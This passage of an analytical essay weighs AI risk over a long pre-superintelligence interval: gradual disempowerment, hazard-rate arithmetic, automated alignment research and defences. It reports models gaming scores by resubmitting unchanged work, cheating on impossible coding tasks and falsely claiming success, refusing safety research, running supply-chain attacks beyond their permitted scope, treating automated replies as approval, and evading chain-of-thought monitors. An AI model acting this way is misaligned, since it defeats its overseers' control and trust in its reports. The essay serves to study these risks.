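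Losses in the economy, culture and the state can also reinforce one another. People without wages have less money to support a newspaper or a political party. A government that collects little tax from them has less reason to protect their income, and AI-generated news and entertainment may persuade them that they should have less say. Kulveit calls the usual replies a "shell game". When he says that automation could leave people with little economic power, critics often answer that the state will redistribute income. When he doubts that the state will still want to, they point to democracy and culture, and when he doubts those, they return to economics or government. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but it relies on an institution that is also losing its need for people.

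### Christiano's earlier account

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a similar outcome in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first half is about goals that are easy to measure. An AI can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can check which methods work, but it can't learn the same way how to help Bob decide whether Alice would improve society. Police could use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime, and investors could grow richer on paper while their AI advisers mislead them about what their money achieves.

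For a while, people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Christiano expects the system to eventually become too complex for this, with no clear moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. People would really be getting richer for some of that time, and countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Both accounts end with people nominally in charge but unable to change much. In Christiano's, this happens because AI systems are misaligned and pursue a measurable substitute for what people want. Kulveit's starts with institutions that no longer depend on people, which could happen even if AI is obedient. Better training methods might therefore solve Christiano's problem during a long interval but leave much of Kulveit's unsolved.

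### A state that no longer depends on wages

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, including $80 billion from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. If a tenth of the workers went on strike for a year, its revenue would fall by about 8%. AI then replaces most of the country's workers. Revenue rises to $300 billion, but only $15 billion now depends on wages, while three AI companies pay $80 billion each. The government would now lose 0.5% of its revenue if a tenth of the remaining workers went on strike for a year, and 27% if one of the AI companies moved abroad.

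The citizens of this country might be richer than before, since the government could afford to pay them all a generous income. But they would have lost one of their main ways of insisting on that income. If the AI companies and the public wanted the same electricity, the government would have a strong financial reason to side with the companies.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens receive substantial benefits but have little power over their rulers. The comparison is therefore better evidence that citizens would lose influence than that they would lose income.

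Resource wealth does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests mineral income and pays residents a dividend, as a precedent for sharing the gains from automation. Both cases suggest new wealth is less dangerous when strong public institutions are already in place.

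A government may also fail to collect the new revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country in which the lasting gains from AI go to foreign owners as licence fees. Taxes on corporate profits, robots and tokens (the units of text that AI models process) mostly failed to capture these fees. Only a tax collected where the income arises, such as a levy on digital services, captured them. If that is right, a country without a leading AI company could lose its wage taxes and gain little in return. The United States and China, where most of the leading companies are, would be closer to the imagined country above.

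### Why this risk depends on time

Gradual disempowerment requires wide use of AI, which takes time even after the technology is good enough, because companies have to reorganise and governments have to change their procedures. People also lose skills slowly. If AI has run a power grid for a year, the former engineers can probably take over again, but after fifteen years there may be few of them left.

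The hazard rate would therefore start near zero and rise as people became more dependent. As an illustration, suppose the yearly chance of an irreversible loss rises steadily by 0.2 percentage points a year, so that h(t) = 0.002t. The cumulative risk over T years is then 1 − e^(−0.001T²):

| Length of interval | Rising hazard | Constant hazard of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.4% | 2% |
| 10 years | 9.5% | 9.5% |
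| 20 years | 33% | 18% |

If the hazard rises this way, a short interval carries very little of the risk, and the second decade is much more dangerous than the first.

A reader commenting on Kulveit's essay thought gradual disempowerment could take anywhere from a few months to several years, rather than decades, because capabilities are rising so fast. Kulveit accepts that his argument matters most if people don't lose control rapidly first. He adds that gradual disempowerment makes a sudden coup more likely.

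If the interval is short, superintelligence would arrive before people had become deeply dependent on weaker AI, while they still had jobs, skills and some power over their governments. But superintelligence would make human work even less necessary than weaker AI would, and institutions would have had less time to prepare. Christiano thinks a very fast takeoff would leave the basic problems much the same, except that they would occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world.

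Some of the risk would thus move to the years after the interval. Total misalignment risk covers only the interval and the step to superintelligence, so it understates the danger of a short interval unless q includes any disempowerment that soon follows that step.

A long interval still adds a danger of its own. Near-human AI might be good enough to replace most workers but not wise enough to help redesign the institutions that depended on them. Kulveit expects that by the time those institutions build superintelligence, weaker AI systems will have spread through them and made the people inside less important. A company in that condition may be worse at deciding what superintelligence should aim for, and the public may be less able to object. A short interval avoids this problem but leaves less time for alignment research.

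### Whether obedient AI can be misaligned

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this misalignment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misalignment from "systemic" risks, which arise from how AI fits into society and can occur without any single system behaving badly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

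Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI-enabled coups, doubts that the argument works without misalignment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, he finds it most convincing when AI systems are somewhat misaligned, or when a few people keep power and everyone else loses it. He thinks everyone could lose power even if researchers solve technical alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

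Kulveit replied that the disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks disempowerment can still happen if aligned AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well, but he agrees that it can't if aligned AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. Davidson answered that even the weaker kind of alignment would make him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

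The definition changes the total. Suppose a ten-year interval carries a 5% risk of an ordinary misalignment catastrophe and an independent 6% risk of permanent disempowerment. In a third of the disempowerment cases, AI systems mislead their users or pursue the wrong aims. If the transition risk q is 10%, the totals are:

| Disempowerment included | Risk added to the interval | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
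| None | 0% | 14.5% |
| Only cases with misaligned AI | 2% | 16.2% |
| All cases | 6% | 19.6% |

A strict definition of misalignment supports the middle row and is the right one for judging what alignment research can prevent. Someone choosing how long the interval should last has more reason to use the bottom row, because people lose their influence in either case. Even the strict total must include any rise in q caused by a weakened public.

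### What people can measure so far

Companies are using more AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents in August, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

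These figures measure AI use, which is necessary for gradual disempowerment but far from sufficient. A firm counts as an adopter whether an employee asks a chatbot to shorten an email or an AI decides whom to hire. The figures also don't distinguish firms that could easily stop using AI from those that could no longer operate without it.

Young workers may already be losing opportunities. In an August 2026 update titled *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find a general loss of work. The gap could matter more later, because someone who never gets a first job as a programmer or accountant won't have the experience to supervise AI in that job ten years on.

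Labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers instead of owners of capital, is closer to what Kulveit's argument is about. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* describes the standard theory, in which automation lowers this share unless the economy creates enough new tasks for people. A long fall while AI spread would fit the argument but wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible, because the share in the United States was already falling in the 2000s, long before companies used language models. Workers could also keep a steady share while losing influence over what their employers and governments do.

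AI companies delegate more work to AI than most companies do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This is probably the most relevant of these numbers, because the work helps determine what later AI systems are like. It is also among the hardest to interpret, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and people still supervised the work. OpenAI similarly said in *Research acceleration*, also published that September, that people still set its research priorities.

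None of this shows that people have lost control. Better evidence would be a case in which the people formally in charge tried to reverse a decision to rely on AI and could not. OpenAI's pauses in August and September suggest that people still have control, since its managers were willing to stop important work, although only for days or weeks.

### Ownership and votes

Davidson's main economic objection is that people will still own capital. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI could invest on their behalf, and if AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. He suggests that a state could give every citizen a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns, so they wouldn't depend on a new government payment each year.

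Kulveit doubts that people could easily invest in the whole of such a fast-changing economy. Property is also only as secure as the state that enforces it, and he fears that officials may come to collect money in people's name without giving them any say over it. He compares this to Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which is named for a king who no longer controls the money it collects. Another reader replied that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and its supporters later drove out James II. On this reading, owners would probably notice and fight an attempt to take their power.

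Ownership is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for people who own little. Davidson agrees that wealth and influence could become extremely concentrated. His investment scheme would have to start while governments were still willing to fund it.

Votes might protect people who own nothing, but *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that democratic oversight already does nothing to reverse the inequality that private power creates. That claim is too strong, since elected governments have introduced progressive taxes and public pensions. But they did much of this when workers could threaten to strike and armies needed conscripts, so it is hard to know how well votes alone would protect people.

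Pensioners are some evidence that people can do well without working. A commenter on Kulveit's essay asked why modern economies support so many people who produce nothing, if institutions serve only the people they need. Another answered that workers care about their relatives. This would protect non-workers less if the workers became unnecessary too. A third cited Belarus, where mass protests after an election did not sway the rulers. But Belarus still needed its workers, so the example also shows that being economically useful doesn't guarantee political power.

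### Whether AI would warn people

Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the main countries and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people, could lose power against their will. If researchers have solved alignment, each leader could ask a truthful and very capable AI whether current policy will lead to disaster, and the leaders could then agree to change it. He also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, because human leaders are often selfish or incompetent.

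Kulveit questions whom such an AI would serve. The company or government that built it may have trained it to protect the institution. If government AI serves the state, officials could end up approving decisions they no longer control. If it serves the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship, though Kulveit expects citizens and other parts of the state to resist this. Davidson responds that officials would foresee their loss of control and change the AI's goals.

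People might also prefer AI that flatters them. Trying to make the strongest case against his own view, Davidson imagines companies that stop selling truthful AI because its warnings make them look bad. In this scenario, customers gradually adopt beliefs that justify whatever they are doing and treat anyone who objects as an enemy. He considers this coherent but unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful about facts users can check, and this honesty may carry over to other subjects.

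Kulveit thinks culture could change what people want even if they stayed rich. He points to anonymous social media accounts, some run by people with very little money, that influence Elon Musk. Davidson replies that people would own the AI systems producing culture, and that an idea that badly harmed its followers would also make them less influential. Both of Davidson's points are weaker if the harm takes decades to appear.

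Good advice also doesn't help if competition prevents anyone from following it. Suppose one company tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible, and another gives the same instruction but adds that people must stay in charge. Kulveit's critics think this condition would barely slow the second company, because an aligned AI could pursue growth just as hard and leave people to decide how to use the results. Others think every new model would need slow and expensive checks. If the checks shrink the careful company by 5% relative to its rival once, it stays 5% smaller however long the interval lasts. If they do so every year, it is 40% smaller after ten years and 64% smaller after twenty. A long interval therefore puts careful companies much further behind if the loss recurs.

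Davidson expects AI systems to reduce this risk. He imagines millions of them working on alignment for years while disempowerment is under way. Mild misalignment would then either disappear or turn out to be something worse, such as deliberate sabotage. His argument depends on how useful AI is for safety research.

### Time to reform

Slow change leaves time to respond, and Davidson thinks people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins. He therefore sees less need to work on it now than on sudden takeovers, where it may be too late to act by the time the danger is obvious.

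Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for a related reason, which is that he thinks they describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In Kulveit's account, every feedback makes the problem worse, whereas real societies also produce strikes, new political movements and leaders who change course. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so fear of AI could cause a major break in politics before the technology does. He calls this a "social singularity".

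This is a strong objection to the idea that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't mean a long interval would be safe. Jedlička thinks opposition might lead to serious social conflict. That conflict could stop governments from handing more power to AI, or push each side to automate its police and army faster. Christiano also expects popular demands for reform, but thinks most would be poorly directed because people would have only a vague sense of what had gone wrong.

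How much the extra time helps depends on when people use it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends passing a tax on AI before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens, and the same timing would suit Davidson's investment scheme. In the imagined country, workers could press for either policy while they still provided most of the government's revenue. If they waited until wages supplied only 5% of it, they would have to rely on their votes and the goodwill of the government and the AI companies.

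## Experiments on whether alignment improves faster than exposure grows

Davidson expects millions of AI systems to work on alignment while people gradually lose influence. Defenders of a long interval rely on a similar expectation when they reply that alignment knowledge can grow faster than exposure (s above g in the earlier model). A capable system is more useful to study than a weak one, and it can also read papers, write code, run experiments and check other models. The systems that create the danger could therefore do much of the work of reducing it.

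### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith calls this strategy "AI for AI safety" and describes it as a contest between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help developers build more capable AI, which then helps them even more. In the safety loop, people get help handling more capable AI from systems they can already use safely. That help could be alignment research, better estimates of risk, or better ways to hold back development, such as chips that let governments check whether others are keeping to a treaty.

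The safety loop must either stay ahead of the capability loop or restrain it. If AI speeds up capability research while people still do most alignment research, Carlsmith thinks disaster is likely unless alignment is fairly easy or developers hold back capability research for a long time.

AI systems could supply a great deal of labour for alignment research. If a company could run the equivalent of a million expert researchers and assigned a fifth of them to alignment, that fifth would do about 33,000 researcher-years of work in two months, which would take 10,000 people more than three years. Even a short interval might be enough if alignment research consists mostly of thinking and short experiments. But if it depends on experiments that run for months, or on people understanding the results, the AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting.

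A long pause also slows the safety loop. As Carlsmith acknowledges, if developers stop making AI more capable, alignment researchers don't get more capable assistants. They only get more hours of work from the ones they have, which helps if the remaining problems need more work, but not if they need a better researcher than any that exists.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that each developer has its own limit on what it can handle safely. One company's safety loop therefore does little about a careless rival unless the company's methods spread or help restrain that rival.

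### The sweet spot

Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is a range of capability in which AI could greatly improve safety but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If people can hold back AI for only a limited time, this may be the best range in which to do it. Pausing earlier would mostly give people more time for their own research, while pausing later would mean working with systems that could already take over. Bostrom's phases lead to similar advice.

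Carlsmith also warns that the sweet spot is much scarier to spend time in than earlier stages. Its AI systems are close to being able to disempower humanity, and people's precautions may be all that prevents them. These systems could also advance AI capabilities very quickly if someone gave them that task. Time in the sweet spot may therefore reduce the transition risk q faster than time at any earlier stage, but the hazard rate is also higher.

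Binder's rule gives a rough limit on how much extra hazard could be acceptable. If q is 20% and AI systems doing research halve it every year, waiting improves the odds as long as the hazard rate is below about 17% a year. If people working without AI halve it only every six years, the limit is about 3%. So waiting in the sweet spot could be worthwhile even at a much higher hazard rate, but only if AI systems reduce q that quickly.

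The sweet spot may not exist, or may be too narrow to use. AI might become able to disempower people before it can help them much, or capabilities might rise so fast that developers pass through the sweet spot in weeks. Carlsmith accepts both possibilities, and he thinks people have good reason to distrust a developer who rushes towards dangerous capabilities while promising to stop at the last moment. Better precautions could widen the range, such as more secure computer networks that might contain a system that could otherwise escape.

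Precautions alone probably can't contain superintelligence. Developers who build it will at some point enter what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it to choose not to.

The most dangerous stage may come fairly early in that zone. One way to compare stages is by their "safety tax", the extra investment developers must make to stay safe at a given level of capability. The tax is plausibly low for AI about as capable as people, highest for mild to moderate superintelligence, and lower again for strong superintelligence.

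A system of roughly human ability would find it hard to build its own power base, hide a large computing operation, or steer a leading AI company whose staff were looking for interference. Stronger systems would find this easier, and they might arrive when AI had automated much more of capability research than of alignment research, because success in capability research is easier to measure. By the time of strong superintelligence, researchers would have had a lot of practice with dangerous systems and probably a better theory of how to align them.

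If this is right, the danger of a long interval depends heavily on how capable AI is during the extra time. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2% a year while AI is near the human level and 5% a year once it is clearly better than people. Over ten years, the cumulative risk is 6.6% if nine of those years are at the lower rate and 36% if only one is.

The argument's assumption of a low tax on near-human AI is doubtful. A low tax is more plausible for one system than for thousands of copies working together, and hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. The argument also depends on AI companies watching for interference, but OpenAI took eight days to notice that attack.

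### What automated researchers have achieved

Some of the best evidence that AI can speed up alignment research comes from an Anthropic experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, power-seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring).

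Five copies worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The copies shared their results and built on one another's methods. They were not allowed to use a stronger model's answers as training data, and they never saw the test questions. The evaluator rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

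For each test, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

If a model's score rose from 40% to 70%, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The evaluator then combined three to five tests for the same fault using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three tests would get a combined score of about 22%, compared with an ordinary average of 35%.

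For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a separate test that the AI researchers didn't know about. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They reduced nearly all the faults in simulated conversations of up to five turns, which are harder to prepare for than fixed questions.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people received $150.

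But this comparison favours the AI. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150, so some of the AI's lead may be luck. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a typical random error of two points, the winner's score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and suggest that AI could supply many promising methods for people to refine.

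Another of their experiments is closer to a long interval, where each model may help to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scored two points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and two points is a small step compared with the distance from near-human AI to superintelligence.

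The experiments covered only faults that researchers already knew how to measure. Developers also often train their models extensively on other tasks afterward, and the experiments didn't test whether the improvements would survive that training.

Research on more serious faults may be slower. One chip can run 150 30-minute training experiments in about three days. If a fault appeared only after an agent had worked for three days, 150 tests in a row would take about 15 months. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. A longer interval would especially help this kind of research, because adding AI researchers can't make a three-day test finish sooner.

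The AI researchers also broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. But another copy of Opus 4.8 did the final checking, and Chen and colleagues note that the AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Misbehaviour across model generations

Laboratory improvements matter only if developers use them and the resulting models behave better. OpenAI's tests suggest that this is happening. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may try to exceed its permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and that Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra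 was significantly less likely than Sol to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls in realistic browsing and office work.

AISI found the opposite when it simulated a security test in which models could attack software outside the permitted scope by inserting malicious code into programs that other people use. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

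| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: exceeds its permitted scope | No figure | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completes an attack outside its scope | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |

AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI designed to block such attacks, so the figures are not estimates of how often customers would see these attacks. But Astra occasionally completed an attack even after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the scope explicit. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites a lower rate from AISI's testing, up to 12% when the instructions left it unclear whether the internet was in scope. The rate evidently depends a great deal on the set-up.

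Part of the rise may reflect greater ability rather than worse alignment, because completing an attack takes skill and GPT-5.5 may have tried attacks it couldn't complete. Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. This is an improvement, but it does little good if the model goes ahead without a real answer. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

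OpenAI's result could also be narrower than it looks. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said in a comment quoted by Transformer that he was not encouraged by specific faults falling from a high rate to almost zero. He thinks this suggests "whack-a-mole", in which a developer trains away particular behaviours without changing the drives behind them. AISI's result fits that explanation, because Astra passed one test inspired by the summer's incidents and did badly on another.

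Results from simulated use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are less dramatic. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports that the most serious of three grades of misbehaviour was about half as common in Astra as in Sol in these tests, while the rates of the two milder grades barely differed between the models. Halving serious misbehaviour in one model generation would be valuable progress. It is also more believable than a drop to zero, because a model that passed a test 300 times without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%.

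An older series of tests, which measured resistance to misuse, also showed improvement. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for earlier generations. But a model that refuses a criminal's request may still pursue its own aims.

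OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra soon after AISI's result. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* linked the decision to the danger that existing safeguards would not be enough for future models. The decision suggests that OpenAI had not solved the problem, although its own test had seemed to show that it had. It also shows that internal tests can stop a release. By December, AISI had nevertheless tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

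### How far the tests can be trusted

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. A model that recognises it is in a simulation may behave better because it expects people to examine its actions, or worse because it believes nobody can get hurt. More capable models will probably recognise simulations more often, which could make alignment seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose two generations of a model both misbehave 10% of the time in real use but never when they recognise a simulation. If the older model recognises 20% of simulations and the newer one 80%, the measured rate falls from 8% to 2%.

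Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their work on larger models by rejecting any training method that made a model more aware of being tested. This sensible rule works only if researchers can detect the awareness, and they often look for it in the model's written reasoning.

That reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. A model's "chain of thought" is the text in which it works through a problem before answering, and developers use monitors to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's reasoning is shorter and more compressed than Sol's, leaving monitors less text to search. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

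Those findings came largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* observes that a model can follow safety restrictions more often while becoming harder to monitor. If this continued through several generations, systems might behave better while people had less reason to be confident that they did. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability without new ways to verify alignment.

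Weaker monitoring alone probably doesn't explain the drop in serious misbehaviour in Codex. If the monitors had simply become half as good, the recorded rates of milder misbehaviour should have halved too. However, a model could still be concealing serious actions more carefully than minor ones.

Comparisons between model generations also become unreliable when companies change their tests. The change log for Astra's system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, shows that OpenAI (2026) updated some alignment tests after publication and removed a plot comparing metrics to reduce confusion. Even when a change corrects a test, two models can be compared only if someone runs both on the same version.

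### Research that nobody can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith considers three objections to relying on AI for safety especially serious. One is that people may not be able to tell whether the AI's research is any good. He replies that this depends on the kind of research. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where experiments can expose a bad idea, and he is fairly optimistic about automating that part. Other work is conceptual, such as deciding which dangers to expect from a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, and people are much worse at judging it.

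He hopes that AI can do a lot of experimental research first, including research on how to check conceptual work. AI could test ways of breaking a hard question into smaller ones, or study a model's internal workings to learn when to trust the model. Developers also have commercial reasons to solve some of these problems, since companies that use AI for medicine or business strategy need to know whether its answers are good.

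Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they think AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment without intending to deceive. If developers train AI on human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Current models already produce misleading work on hard tasks. The paper cites tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

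Even correct papers could lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose people start with a 50% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own aims, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is doing so falls to 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rest on the same false assumption and are worthless, the chance falls only to about 5%. AIs that do research and have the same weights and training are particularly likely to share assumptions, just as models from similar developers may share faults.

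Scientists usually correct such errors by trying again. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will work for alignment, because people may discover the error only after a misaligned system is in use. Their argument is strong for superintelligence but weaker for a near-human system that people can contain and withdraw.

### Sabotage and dangerous options

Another objection is that a misaligned AI might deliberately do bad safety research while doing good work on other subjects. Carlsmith answers that the first AIs to do safety research may not have such aims, particularly if they resemble current models. Developers could use systems that work only on short, limited tasks, or look for hidden aims and try to train them away. As a last resort, they could give a suspect system only work that people can check thoroughly, and use the results to build one they trust more.

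The evidence on sabotage is mildly encouraging about current models, but sabotage is hard to detect. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* found no confirmed sabotage when four leading models worked as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, although two Claude models frequently refused to help with safety research. Refusals are less harmful than sabotage, but they still slow safety research. In Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, neither leading models nor people with AI assistance reliably found the sabotage planted in nine research projects. The lack of confirmed sabotage in the UK AISI study is therefore less reassuring than it would be if detection were reliable.

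The remaining objection is that any AI able to help much would also be able to disempower humanity, so people would need to align it before they could safely use its help. Carlsmith answers that AI might reach a "sweet spot" where it can do alignment research as well as top human researchers but cannot yet overcome well-prepared human defences. Aligning such an AI also seems easier than aligning a superintelligence. Some critics think that AI cannot help safely until people make radical progress in alignment. If they are right, extra years with near-human AI add exposure but little progress from the safety loop.

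Carlsmith doesn't use these replies to argue for a fast transition. He thinks that rushing the research while capabilities explode would be extremely dangerous, even with good AI researchers. He also fears that companies will spend too little on safety research, or that AI will learn to do capability research much earlier than safety research. A long interval gives researchers more time, but it doesn't make companies more willing to fund their work.

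### What a fair measure would include

A lower rate of misbehaviour in tests doesn't mean that the hazard rate has fallen. Write the hazard rate as

h = E × m × d,

where E is exposure in hours of AI work per year, m is the number of serious misaligned actions per hour, and d is the chance that one such action causes a catastrophe. If m halves while E grows by 65%, the hazard rate falls by about 17%, as long as d stays the same. If d also rises by half because the new models are better at causing damage, the hazard rate increases by about 24%.

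Alignment tests usually measure something like m, while d can change quickly. In December, AISI described a simulated company network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed to take over. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The typical cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff defended the network, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended. Even so, an unauthorised action by GPT-6.2 Astra could do much more harm than the same decision by Sol.

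A fair measure would therefore count harm per unit of exposure, and it would compare models in two ways. One comparison would hold capability fixed, by testing an older model against a newer one of equal ability. The other would follow the best model available each year. These invented figures show how the results could differ:

| Model | Expected harm per million hours |
|---|---|
| Best model in 2026 | 100 |
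| Equally capable model in 2027 | 40 |
| Best model in 2027 | 120 |

In this example, better alignment methods have cut harm at fixed capability by 60%, but the most capable systems have become 20% more dangerous per hour. The change in the most capable systems matters more if capabilities rise quickly. In a long interval where capabilities barely rise, the hazard depends mainly on harm at fixed capability and on how many systems people run. A slow interval could therefore become safer each year even if alignment methods were improving too slowly to make a fast one safe.

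None of the experiments described here measures all of this. The simulated use of Codex comes closest, because it compares how often two models misbehave in similar work, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm or hold capability fixed. Chen and colleagues keep the small model fixed while changing its training, so their results isolate progress in alignment methods. But they measure test scores in models that nobody was using for real work. To measure everything, developers would have to keep some tests secret and unchanged for years, run them on old and new models of equal ability, and publish how much people use each model and what harm it does.

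## Whether society's defences grow faster than the threat

In the formula h = E × m × d, better alignment lowers m, the rate of serious misaligned actions, and society can lower d, the chance that such an action causes a catastrophe. An AI that tries to steal money is less likely to succeed if banks run secure software, and one that tries to start an epidemic does less damage if doctors can detect and treat the disease early. Companies can log what AI agents do and look for unusual activity, and well-aligned AI systems can work against misaligned ones. If these defences improve faster than AI's ability to do harm, a long interval could be fairly safe even with some misaligned systems running.

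### Where defences can act

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this approach adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability, given how widely it has spread, so it excludes changing the AI or restricting who can use it.

In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write fake emails that trick a weapons company's staff into giving away access to its files. The company can make its employees' contact details hard to find, so that fewer emails arrive (avoidance). It can train employees to recognise the emails and let only a few people open the sensitive files (defence). It can keep some misleading documents among the real ones, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files learns less from them (remedy). Most of these measures would work equally well against an AI agent that sent the emails on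 its own initiative, though the threat of prison, another form of avoidance, probably wouldn't deter it.

Several weak defences can add up to a strong one. If avoidance, defence and remedy each stop half of the attempts that reach them, one attempt in eight causes serious harm. If each stops three-quarters, one in 64 does. This assumes the defences fail independently, but a capable AI might defeat all of them at once by taking over the network they run on.

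### The adaptation buffer

The first model with a dangerous ability usually needs an enormous amount of computing power, but within a couple of years a model with the same ability may run on a gaming laptop. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", because defenders know what is coming and can prepare for it. She doubts that governments could keep such an ability scarce forever. She compares the problem to nuclear control in a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

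Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of models with a new ability, and researchers can get better at predicting the ability. If researchers foresee a hacking ability three months before any model has it, and open-weight models gain it six months after the first model does, defenders have nine months to prepare.

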